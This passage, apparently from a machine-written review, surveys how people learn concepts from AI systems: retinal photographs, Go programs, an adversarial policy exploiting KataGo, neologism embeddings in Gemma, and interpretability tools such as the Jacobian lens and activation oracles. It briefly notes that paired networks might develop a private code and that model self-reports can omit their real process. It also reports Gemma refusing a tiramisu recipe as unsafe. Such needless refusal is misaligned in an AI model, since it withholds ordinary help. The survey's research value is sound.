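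To check their reading of these pictures, the researchers turned their impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "male retinas have more branching vessels", and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. Four of the five concerned blood vessels, which were longer and more branched in men and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The fifth was that the area around the optic disc was darker in men. Economists have used a related method to draw hypotheses from photographs of criminal defendants.

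The second round of testing, on a larger sample, showed that the first had exaggerated the differences. In the first sample, the men's vessels had 379 branches on average and the women's had 329. In the larger sample, the averages were 351 and 335, with a typical spread of about 60 within each sex. Given one retina from a man and one from a woman, a person who counted the branches perfectly and chose the retina with more would pick the man's only about 58% of the time.

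Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson took about 15 minutes. Participants saw a short illustrated presentation, then chose the man's retina in each of 50 pairs of photographs and found out whether they were right. Before and after the lesson, they judged 100 pairs without feedback.

| Group | Before the lesson | During practice, with feedback | After the lesson |
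|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups went from guessing to getting about two-thirds right, and the ophthalmologists' training gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Novices in that study performed about as well as professionals once somebody pointed out the feature to look for, even though the task had a reputation for taking years to master. In both cases, finding the right feature seems to have been harder than learning to use it.

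The participants also did about as well as the network the ideas came from, which would score 66% on the same kind of choice with one set of photographs and 73% with another. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the participants may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. Networks trained on far more photographs score over 90%, presumably using information that nobody has yet extracted.

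But people may have learned some of what they knew from the practice pairs. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a person who measured all five differences perfectly would score about 65%, if the differences were independent. The real limit is probably lower because several of the differences describe the same vessels, yet the participants reached 66% by eye. Either the test photographs differed more than usual, or people picked up other clues while they practised with feedback. The study apparently had no group that practised without seeing the presentation, so it measured C_ex but not C in Michie's standard, and it can't separate the effect of the presentation from the effect of the practice.

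The drop from practice to the final test is also hard to interpret, because the practice pairs may have been easier or people may have done better while getting feedback. The researchers did not retest anyone later to see whether they still had the skill.

The researchers checked their hypotheses against the patients' recorded sex, not against the network's answers. Even complete success would therefore show only that people had learned f, the true difference between men's and women's retinas.

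### What Go players took from the programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Professionals have studied the games of superhuman programs since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. No researcher isolated a concept or designed a lesson for them, so their study is closer to how people would learn from machines in ordinary life.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who worked on such systems. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, explains that move 37 looked like a mistake because it was a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line from the edge, and players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. He says that players now regard move 37 as reasonable. He also says that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over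 many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play.

Silver's account shows that players adopted particular moves, but not that they became better at Go. Shin and colleagues tried to measure whether they had improved in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which covers 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have played. Professionals' moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

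The timing fits the idea that players learned from the programs, but other changes in the same few years, such as changes in how much professionals practised online, could have produced the same pattern. If most professionals gained access to strong programs at about the same time, there is no suitable comparison group. Researchers could still check whether players who started using the programs earlier also improved earlier.

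It is also hard to tell what the players learned. A program graded their play, so a professional who memorises the program's usual opening will score higher even without understanding why the moves work. Moves in the middle of the game are better evidence of understanding, because each game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. A player who understands why the program's moves work should play better there too.

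### Learning a program's weakness

People have also learned from one machine how another fails. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its games revealed that KataGo misjudges one kind of encircling position and can lose a large group of stones without reacting to the danger. Amateurs could still easily beat the attacking program.

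Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method by studying its games. He then beat KataGo in nearly every game of a match, without computer help during play. No human could expect to do that by playing ordinary Go well.

Pelrine had learned part of z, the machine's errors, and he used it in new games against an opponent that punishes most mistakes. His success shows that a person can understand a weakness in a system that is far better than they are at the task as a whole, though it doesn't show how many others could learn the same thing. A program had to search for the weakness, and people then had to work out from its games what it was doing. Pelrine didn't find it by studying explanations of KataGo's good moves.

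### A tutor for planning

In medicine and Go, nobody knew exactly what the machine's concept was. Callaway and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve People's Planning Strategies* (2022) by using a task in which a computer can calculate the best way to plan. Participants chose a route through a network of locations that each hid a gain or a loss. They could look at a location before setting out, but had to pay for each look. Planning well therefore depends on where to look first and when to stop looking.

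In the main version, the largest gains and losses lay at the ends of the routes. The computer found that the best strategy was to inspect the final destinations first and, after finding a very good one, to stop looking and go there. People tend to start with the first few steps, which matter much less. The researchers built a tutor that checked each choice participants made about where to look. It made them wait if the choice was poor, and showed them what they should have done under the best strategy.

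People who practised with this tutor planned better than people who practised without it or received more conventional feedback. The advantage carried over to a harder task, and some of it remained when participants returned for a later test. This is one of the few experiments to test both transfer and memory. The tutor also worked in another environment, where a different strategy was best.

The experiment shows that a machine can find a useful strategy and teach it to people without an expert in between. However, the strategy was simple enough for a participant to state in a sentence. It was best only for an artificial task with known costs and rewards, so anyone who uses it elsewhere has to judge whether the same conditions hold.

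### When people pass a machine's idea on

*Hybrid Social Learning in Human-Algorithm Cultural Transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) tested whether people pass on strategies they learn from a machine. Players in a chain each saw how the previous player had solved a planning problem. In some chains, one player was an algorithm that did not share people's usual biases. The person right after the algorithm did better than usual, but the improvement soon disappeared along the chain. People tended to drop the parts of the solution that went against their own inclinations.

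In the group's more hopeful *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025), people learned a machine's strategy, understood it and preserved it as they passed it on. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this requires a strategy that is hard for people to discover by themselves, that they can learn, and that offers a clear advantage.

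The last condition may explain much of what happened in Go. A professional who plays a better opening wins more games, and other professionals notice. A pathologist who spots fat beside a tumour gets no such signal, because the patient may live for years, and many patients with the feature survive while others without it die. A mistaken version of the concept could therefore spread between hospitals before anyone noticed.

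### How rarely studies let people learn

Far more experiments have examined people working with an AI system than people learning from one. A meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI found that the two together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from that meta-analysis to see whether participants had had much chance to learn.

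People mostly had not learned from the machines in these 74 studies. The typical study lasted one session, with 30 decisions and no practice. Only 10 studies gave people the right answer after their decisions, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. None of the studies compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't.

Berger and colleagues therefore had to compare different studies. When people saw the AI's explanations without learning the right answers, the pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of its two members. When people got both explanations and right answers, the pair did 0.30 better, but the plausible values range from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better, so there may be no benefit. The 0.30 figure comes from 24 results in at most four studies, which may have differed in other ways too.

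The pattern makes sense, because an explanation can sound equally convincing whether the machine is right or wrong. Someone who learns the outcome can begin to see which kinds of explanation go with mistakes. But the participants in these studies had the AI's advice while they worked, so they may have learned only when to trust it. A study cannot find lasting learning unless people have opportunities to learn, and Berger and colleagues counted few such opportunities.

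### Comparing the cases

| Case | How the concept was found | Whether people could name it | Performance without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tumours | Clustering of tissue, then description by pathologists | Yes, though the name may not fit the whole cluster | Two pathologists graded slides over about three months |
| Retinas | Hypotheses from altered images, then tests on new photographs | Yes, as five differences | Better immediately after the lesson, with no later test |
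| Professional Go | Players studied the programs' games | Some moves, but often not the reasons for them | Better moves in professional games, but the cause is uncertain |
| KataGo's weakness | Another program searched for it | Yes | One amateur won repeatedly |
| Planning | A computer calculated the best strategy | Yes | Better at a later test and on a harder task |

In every case, people could use what they had learned when working without the machine, which most studies of human–AI teams don't show. There is less evidence that the skill lasts. The planning experiment tested this directly. The pathologists kept grading slides for weeks after their training, but L'Imperio and colleagues don't report whether the pathologists' agreement changed over that time.

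In most of these cases, people could also say what they had learned. This may be partly because of how the researchers chose what to teach. Wulczyn and colleagues followed up a cluster that pathologists could describe, and Delavari and colleagues tested only differences they could put into words. Ideas that people couldn't describe were left out of the lessons. The retinal networks that score over 90% may well rely on some of these ideas, and the success of the lessons is little evidence of whether such ideas could be taught.

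## Can a machine's concept be put into words?

The lessons on tumours and retinas depended on people finding words for what a network had picked out. One group of researchers thinks existing words will often be inadequate, and that people and machines need new ones for ideas they don't share. The group has also tried getting a language model to explain such words in ordinary English.

### The case for new words

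Hewitt and colleagues argue that a familiar word for a machine's concept can mislead, because human and machine concepts differ even where they seem to overlap. Researchers who speak of a "sentiment neuron" may overlook the cases where it doesn't match what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them to look for the differences.

New words also save effort. Suppose the peach program approves fruit whose skin near the stem is dull but not dry, unless the peach is very small. The packers would soon tire of saying this and invent a word for it. They could then combine the new word with others, just as "houseboat" and "courthouse" build on "house".

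One reply is that we already have all the words we need, since people often extend their knowledge by combining old words into longer descriptions, and a long enough description might capture a machine's concept. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but say it could be cumbersome. They argue that people would communicate badly if they had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

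This concession weakens the argument considerably. The title of their paper claims that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary, but the argument supports only the claim that doing so would be slow and that familiar words could mislead us. If a paragraph of ordinary English can teach the concept, the new word is an abbreviation for that paragraph. If no paragraph can, inventing a word won't be enough, because people still have to find out what it means. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They add that the learner must be able to grasp the concept with help, even if she couldn't find it alone.

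A word might still help someone who is learning from examples, because she could use it to see which examples belong together. The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they studied. Giving invented names to half of those concepts would show whether a name makes a concept easier to learn.

### Adding a word to a language model

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token in its vocabulary has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. *Neologism learning* adds a token that the model has never seen and searches for an embedding that gives it the right meaning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this as follows:

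1. They froze the model, so that none of its existing numbers could change, and gave the new word the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single", as a starting point.
2. They collected questions with two answers each, one that showed the concept and one that the model would normally give. To each question they added a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new word.
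3. They adjusted the new word's embedding, and nothing else, until the request made the model likely to give answers that showed the concept.
4. They asked the model what the word meant.

The third step is to find the embedding E that minimises the average of a loss L(x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the question with the request, y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept and y⁻ is the usual answer. The simplest loss is −log p(y⁺ | x), which falls as the model gives y⁺ a higher probability. A loss that also rewards the model for favouring y⁺ over y⁻ gave better results. Everything else stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

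The method can teach human concepts to machines as well as machine concepts to people. In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues used it to teach a human idea of variety to Gemma, a language model from Google. When they asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Ten random guesses would include a randomly chosen target 69% of the time, but 100 guesses from Gemma had only about a 20% chance of including it. A word trained to mean "different from the previous answer" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

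To put Gemma's own idea of a good answer into a word instead, the researchers had Gemma score its answers and trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When they asked for the opposite, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma gave the "extremely" good answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the opposite ones 3.2.

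The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards by reading these answers, so this is a small example of people learning a machine's concept. But nobody tested how well they could predict Gemma's scores for new answers, and the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 is modest.

### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call a model's description of a new word a *self-verbalization*. A model can easily make up a description, so they check it with *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word in the request with the description, and measure how much of the behaviour returns:

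share of the gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers scored 1.6 out of 10 for flattery, and the flattering answers used in training scored 8.5. Gemma gave "unrivaled" as one synonym for the flattery word. Asking for "an unrivaled answer" raised the score to 3.3, which closed about 25% of the gap.

The researchers tested seven concepts on 100 new questions each. To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turn the replies into one instruction.

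| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Values above 100% mean the answers showed more of the concept than the training answers did. For most concepts, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves. This is surprising because Gemma was trained only on answers, without any description of what they had in common.

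Some of the synonyms that worked would make little sense to a person. The researchers call these *machine-only synonyms*. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a failure until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

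Gemma's explanation of the word was false as well as odd. It defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and then listed "lack" among other words for absence. A description can therefore change the model's behaviour even when the explanation given with it is invented.

Other synonyms may have come from the word whose embedding was the starting point. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These did shorten Gemma's answers, but a person asked for a precise answer might also keep it short. Starting the new word for the same concept from several unrelated words would show which synonyms come from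 the concept rather than the starting word.

### What plug-in evaluation leaves untested

A description can do well in plug-in evaluation without being accurate, because the evaluation only tests how the description makes the model behave. The training answers for the "wrong answers" concept came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. But the long description contained instructions to reply with a random word from a small list or a random string of characters, to leave sentences unfinished and to misspell words. It still closed 127% of the gap, because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer. Someone who read it would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent but false answer as an example of the concept.

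The summary step could also add information that was missing from Gemma's descriptions. For the "like" concept, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma used "like" in its replies and wrote this into the instruction. If so, Gemini inferred the concept from examples.

A description that works on the model may fail to teach a person, as "lack" would. The reverse can happen too. In the earlier paper, the researchers asked Gemma in plain English for answers of a specified length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Anyone can understand that request, but in their tests the ordinary model never gave an answer of the requested length. If a machine's concept had been "between 600 and 1,000 words long", a perfect description of it would have failed plug-in evaluation.

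Researchers would have to test people to find out whether a description teaches them the concept. They could show one group the description, then pairs of new answers, one that the model gave with the word and one without, and ask which answer in each pair shows the concept. A second group could read a description of some other concept, and a third could study examples with no description. For "wrong answers", the test should include fluent falsehoods as well as gibberish, since these distinguish the description from the original concept.

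People already understand brevity and flattery, so even a good result with those concepts would teach us little about machine-unique knowledge. Another word that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained would be a harder test. It means answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer, a property people have no ready description for. Requests using this word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests that gave five examples instead. If Gemma could describe the word well enough for people to pick out the more probable answers, they would have learned something new about Gemini.

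It isn't clear how often a model could produce such a description. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, says that the researchers don't know when self-verbalization works. It also says that models may do worse on concepts less closely tied to particular words. Many of the concepts people most want to learn from machines may be of this kind.

### What a model is ready to say

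A model can describe a concept faithfully only if the parts of the network that produce its descriptions have access to the information behind its behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines when this is the case, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words a given pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the activations at the last layer, and average the result over 1,000 passages of text:

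J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ for those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ gives their typical effect on the last layer, which the model's output step converts into a score for every token. Averaging over many passages shows what the activations generally make the model likely to produce, regardless of what it produces in any one sentence.

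The lens gives each token its own direction in the space of activations. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly in the lens just before the model gave it as its answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, without changing the rest of the activations, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers then measured how much of a concept's representation the model uses when it reports on the concept. They made a vector for each concept by recording the model's activations after a request to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part made up of 16 token directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the new concept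 among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials. Swaps that used the token directions themselves succeeded in 88%.

The model also used these directions in reasoning that it didn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" while it was working out the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

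Other skills did not depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking line length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

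The model evidently had the information in both cases, but it used a reportable version only when the task required one. According to Anthropic, a model that couldn't use these reportable representations still produced fluent language and recalled simple facts, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

A model's self-description could therefore be sincere, in that it matches what the model has available to report, and still leave out the process the model uses. A skilled peach sorter's account of her own method may have the same gap. In the line-length experiment the reported number was about right, but we can't assume that a report will be as accurate for a concept that nobody can check by counting.

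The figure of 6% to 7% is a share of the variation in the activations, and much of the remainder may be routine information about grammar or position. It doesn't mean that a model can describe only 6% to 7% of what it knows. The lens can name a concept only if the concept corresponds to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw lists of tokens they couldn't interpret. They don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

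A tool that reports only existing tokens will either miss a concept that has no name or split it across several familiar words. Researchers can test the lens on other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But finding an unnamed concept will probably take more than a list of words.

### Turning activations into sentences

Some methods produce whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives the activations and a question in English, such as what the other model is thinking about, and replies in English. Earlier systems were built for narrow tasks, such as describing what a model believed about its user. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on a wider mixture of tasks. They report that it could also answer questions quite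 unlike those in its training, and could even recover information that a model had learned through fine-tuning but that was not in the model's input text.

An oracle can express relations between ideas that a list of separate words can't. But its answers depend on what it has learned to read as well as on what the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates these two factors and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the other model lacks it.

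Oracles also often reply even when their confidence is low, according to an earlier warning quoted in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). The paper cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. For example, "The model is processing information about fruit" might be true of the peach program at every moment, so it would teach the sorter nothing.

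One way to reduce invented answers is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only if most of the replies agree on it. This removes unstable guesses, but if the oracle consistently misinterprets a concept, its wrong answer will be kept.

A related method, which Gurnee and colleagues mention, trains one network to describe activations in text and another to rebuild them from that text. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must carry much of the information. As with "lack", though, the test only measures what a machine can recover from the words. Two networks trained together might also develop a private code, as a teacher and a student network can.

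### Teaching in conversation

All of these methods produce one description for everybody, but a grandmaster and a beginner need different explanations of the same chess plan. Kim and colleagues propose a conversational form of teaching, *agentic interpretability*, that is meant to adapt to each person. It has three core properties. The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification the person hasn't asked for. The explanation develops over several turns. The model builds up a picture of what the person knows and misunderstands, while the person builds up a picture of the model.

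The first of these pictures is a learner model, which the teacher can correct during the lesson by talking with the learner. If a learner thinks the rule is "odd numbers", the teacher can find this out and show her a counterexample.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If it found that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvring, it could introduce an idea under an invented name, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles suited to that player and answer questions about them. The player could then use the name to ask where the idea applies.

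Kim and colleagues suggest several ways to measure success. For an input x and an output y, the machine's concept gives an answer c = f(x, y). In chess, c might be whether super_chess_37 applies to a position. After the conversation, the person gives her own answer ĉ for each of a set of new cases, and her score, called held-out agreement, is how often ĉ equals c. If researchers can't get the machine's answers for new cases, they can measure performance on a task instead, such as whether the player's rating improves. For people who want to improve a model, the test is whether what they learned helps them change its behaviour as they intended. Kim and colleagues recognise that this test might measure how good the new model is more than how well anyone understood the old one.

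Teaching through conversation is hard to evaluate because the person's replies determine what the model says next, so no two people receive the same lesson. Kim and colleagues describe the human as "entangled" in the method. A researcher can't repeat a lesson exactly or change one part while holding the rest constant. Lessons also vary because a model can reply differently to nearly identical questions.

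Researchers could still run a controlled experiment despite these problems. They could randomly assign people to talk with the model or read a fixed explanation, then compare the groups' average scores on new cases. People in a third group could each read a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would contain the same kind of material but respond to another person's misunderstandings. If people who had their own conversations scored higher than those who read transcripts, the likely reason would be that the lesson adapted to them or that they took an active part in it.

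Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing a method, because tests on people are slow and expensive. This may help discard bad lessons early, but it can't replace a final test on people. In the 2025 trial on locating faults, language models preferred detailed explanations that did not help people learn. A language model might also learn well from a word like "lack" even if people couldn't.

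The model may be a poor source of information about itself too. Kim and colleagues accept that models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as fluent speakers can't state the grammar of their own language. They hope a person can help by asking the model what it would do in hypothetical cases, so the two can work out the pattern together. The person should then run the model on those cases, because its predictions could be wrong. The model could write a summary at the end of the conversation for other people to check.

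Kim and colleagues' paper sets out a research programme with hypothetical examples, and doesn't report a trial with human learners. Of the experiments described so far, the computer tutor for planning comes closest to what the paper proposes, because it responded to each participant's mistakes. But it held no conversation and did not have to work out what the participant believed, so its success is only indirect evidence that a tutor doing both would work.

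## How would a loop of human testing and model refinement work?

The computer tutor for planning corrected people while they practised. Researchers can also correct the lesson itself. They teach it to one group, use the group's mistakes to work out what went wrong, change something, and teach another group. None of the experiments described so far repeats this cycle until people's answers match the machine's.

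### The procedure

1. The team saves one version of the machine and uses it throughout. It also writes down the target, including whether people should learn about the world or about the machine's behaviour, mistakes included.
2. It divides its cases into three sets, one for lessons, one for tests along the way, and one that stays sealed until the end.
3. It builds a lesson, using a learner model to predict what people will conclude from it.
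4. It teaches the lesson to people who are new to the material.
5. It tests them without the machine's help, on random cases and on separating cases.
6. It looks for the rule that best fits each person's answers, wrong ones included.
7. It changes one thing and goes back to step 3, with new people and new cases.

The people have to be new because, if someone has sat through two lessons, either one could have caused the improvement. The team can use the prediction in step 3 to check its learner model. If people's answers differ from the prediction, the team should correct the model before using it to choose more examples.

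The team should decide when to stop before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to stop at the first good one. For example, it could give each person 20 separating cases and require 16 correct answers to pass. Someone who guesses between two answers will pass less than 1% of the time, and someone who applies the right rule nine times in ten will pass about 96% of the time. The team might stop once four out of five new learners pass. It would then test a larger group once on the sealed cases and report that result.

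The sealed test protects against mistaking luck for success. If no lesson is good enough but each round has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one in ten rounds is about 40%. The team also needs a rule for giving up, such as stopping after two changes in a row that don't raise the pass rate.

### An invented example

A hypothetical classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into suspicious and harmless. Its makers have edited photographs and found that its answer depends on how ragged the lesion's border is, and that changing the colour alone makes no difference. Lesions with ragged borders are usually dark as well.

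The team uses typical examples of each kind to teach 40 people, who then give the classifier's answer on 90% of ordinary photographs but only 40% of photographs where colour and border point to different answers. Guessing would give 50%, so the group leans towards colour. Out of 20 such photographs, 25 people match the classifier on about 2 each, and the other 15 match it on about 18 each. Most people have therefore learned colour, and the rest have learned the border. The lesson allowed both conclusions because nearly every ragged lesion in it was dark.

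The next lesson holds colour fixed. Each pair of photographs shows two lesions of the same brown, one with a smooth border and one with a ragged border, along with the classifier's answer to each, so colour can't explain why the answers differ. This follows *variation theory*, an account of human learning in which people learn what defines a concept when some aspects of the examples vary and others stay constant. Gebreegziabher and colleagues based their tool for teaching machines on this theory. The tool prints the unchanged words of an example in grey and the changed words in black, so that the user sees the difference at once. A lesson on lesions could outline the border for the same purpose.

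Someone who sees only brown lesions might conclude that the classifier uses the border for brown lesions and colour for the rest. The lesson therefore also needs pairs of lesions with the same border but different colours, which the classifier labels the same way. The test also has to include lesions of different colours.

The team teaches 40 new people. Their agreement on ordinary photographs is still about 90%, but on new separating photographs it has risen from 40% to 76%, an improvement that testing on ordinary photographs alone would have missed. This time 32 people pass, averaging about 18 right, and the other 8 average 4. The pass rate has reached 80%, but with 40 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, so the final group should be larger.

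Before opening the sealed cases, the team looks at the remaining mistakes. Most of the 32 people who follow the border have missed the same two photographs, in which dark hairs lie across the edge of the lesion. They called these lesions harmless, but the classifier labeled them suspicious. Biopsies show that the people were right. The classifier seems to treat the hairs as part of a ragged border.

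Two photographs can't prove this, so the team should collect more lesions with hair and check them against biopsies. If the pattern holds, the next step depends on the target. Doctors who are learning to diagnose should keep their own answer, and the makers of the classifier should repair the classifier. An overseer who has to predict the classifier's answers should learn that hair misleads it.

### Deciding what to change

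The team in the example changed only the lesson, but other results would call for other changes.

| What the team finds | What it can change | Effect on the machine's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| People follow a different rule that also fits the lesson | The lesson | None |
| People follow the explanation correctly, but the explanation doesn't match the machine | The explainer, meaning the program or person that describes the machine's concept | None |
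| No lesson or explanation works | The machine, through retraining | May remove the concept |
| People disagree with the machine and turn out to be right | The machine, or the target of the lesson | Removes an error if the repair works |

The team can't tell from a low score which of these has happened. Yang and colleagues argue that researchers can test the target, the explanation and the learner model semi-independently, without waiting for the result of the whole lesson. In the lesion example, the explanation is that a ragged border means "suspicious". Software could measure the raggedness of 1,000 lesions, apply that rule literally, and compare the results with the classifier's answers. If the rule matches the classifier on only 70% of photographs, so would a student who applied it perfectly, and the team needs a better explanation. If the rule matches on 98% and people match on far fewer,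 the explanation is sound and the problem is in how people learn it.

Retraining the machine is riskier, because it can raise agreement by removing the concept worth teaching. Suppose the classifier is right about 92% of lesions, and people who judge by colour are right about 85%. If the team retrains the classifier with a strong enough reward for agreeing with those people, it will start judging by colour too. The loop will seem to have succeeded because agreement will be nearly perfect, but the classifier's accuracy will have fallen to 85% and people will not have learned to use borders.

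The loss can also be too small to notice. If an unfamiliar concept changes the machine's answer in only 2% of cases, removing it can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, which a team could mistake for chance. The team should compare the old and new versions on cases where the old one was right and people were wrong. For conversations meant to improve a model, Kim and colleagues suggest limiting how much the new version may differ from the old one in other respects.

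Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that researchers may accept a less accurate description if the model exposes a fundamental mechanism, because others can build on the mechanism and restore the detail later. They also say that people can understand complex systems when the explanation is broken into simpler steps, as when someone learns to operate a nuclear reactor. This is a reason to try dividing a lesson into smaller parts before simplifying the machine. If the team does retrain the machine, it can keep the original in use and teach from the simpler version as an intermediate stage.

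Gebreegziabher and colleagues' tool runs the loop in the opposite direction, with the user teaching the model. It looks for examples that the model's current rule would probably label wrongly, asks the user to label them, and retrains the model on the answers. In a study with 18 participants, people said that this helped them understand both the model and the data. The method suits concepts that the user defines, such as what counts as a sandwich. But with the lesion classifier, a user who believed that colour was what mattered would train the model to stop using the border concept.

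### Choosing the model that people follow fastest

Researchers can also give people a say in which machine to use. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, wanted a model that was accurate and also easy to follow. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) p(M)

The first term measures how well M fits the data X, and the second measures how easy M is to follow. Researchers usually estimate the second term from something a computer can count, such as the number of branches in a *decision tree*, a chart of questions that leads to an answer. Lage and colleagues measured it with people. Participants saw a tree and a case x, and worked out what answer the tree would give. The score for that case was

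score(x, M) = time limit − average time people took

or zero if the average was over the limit. The average score over a sample of cases gave p(M), up to a constant.

The researchers trained 500 trees for each of two tasks that they later tested on people. One was to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and the other was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They considered only trees that were at least 95% accurate on the mushroom task or 80% accurate on the census task.

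Testing every tree on people would have taken too long, so the researchers tested one tree per round and used the results to estimate the times for the rest, assuming that trees relying on similar features take similar times. They then tested the tree with the lowest μ − σ, where μ is the estimated time and σ is the uncertainty in the estimate. For example, a tree with an estimate of 24 seconds and an uncertainty of 9 scores 15, so it would be tested before a tree with an estimate of 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 2, which scores 18. The rule favours trees that are probably quick, but it can also select trees whose times are very uncertain.

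Nine machine-learning researchers took the mushroom quizzes and seven took the census quizzes. Each quiz had eight questions. Average times fell over the loop's ten rounds. Practice probably explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. But the groups were small, and Lage and colleagues found no statistically significant differences.

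The loop selected a tree with few branches and short paths for the mushroom task, and a tree that used few features for the census task. If these trends are real, no single count, such as the number of branches or features, could have replaced the human testers in both tasks.

This experiment tested how fast people can read a model that is in front of them, and did not teach them anything they had to remember. The accuracy threshold limited how much accuracy the loop could lose. But two equally accurate trees may rely on different features, so the tree people read fastest could still lack an unfamiliar idea that another contains. Lage and colleagues note that researchers can replace response time with another task or measure. A loop for teaching concepts could use the number of separating cases that people get right after a lesson.

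### Naming what a network saw in photographs

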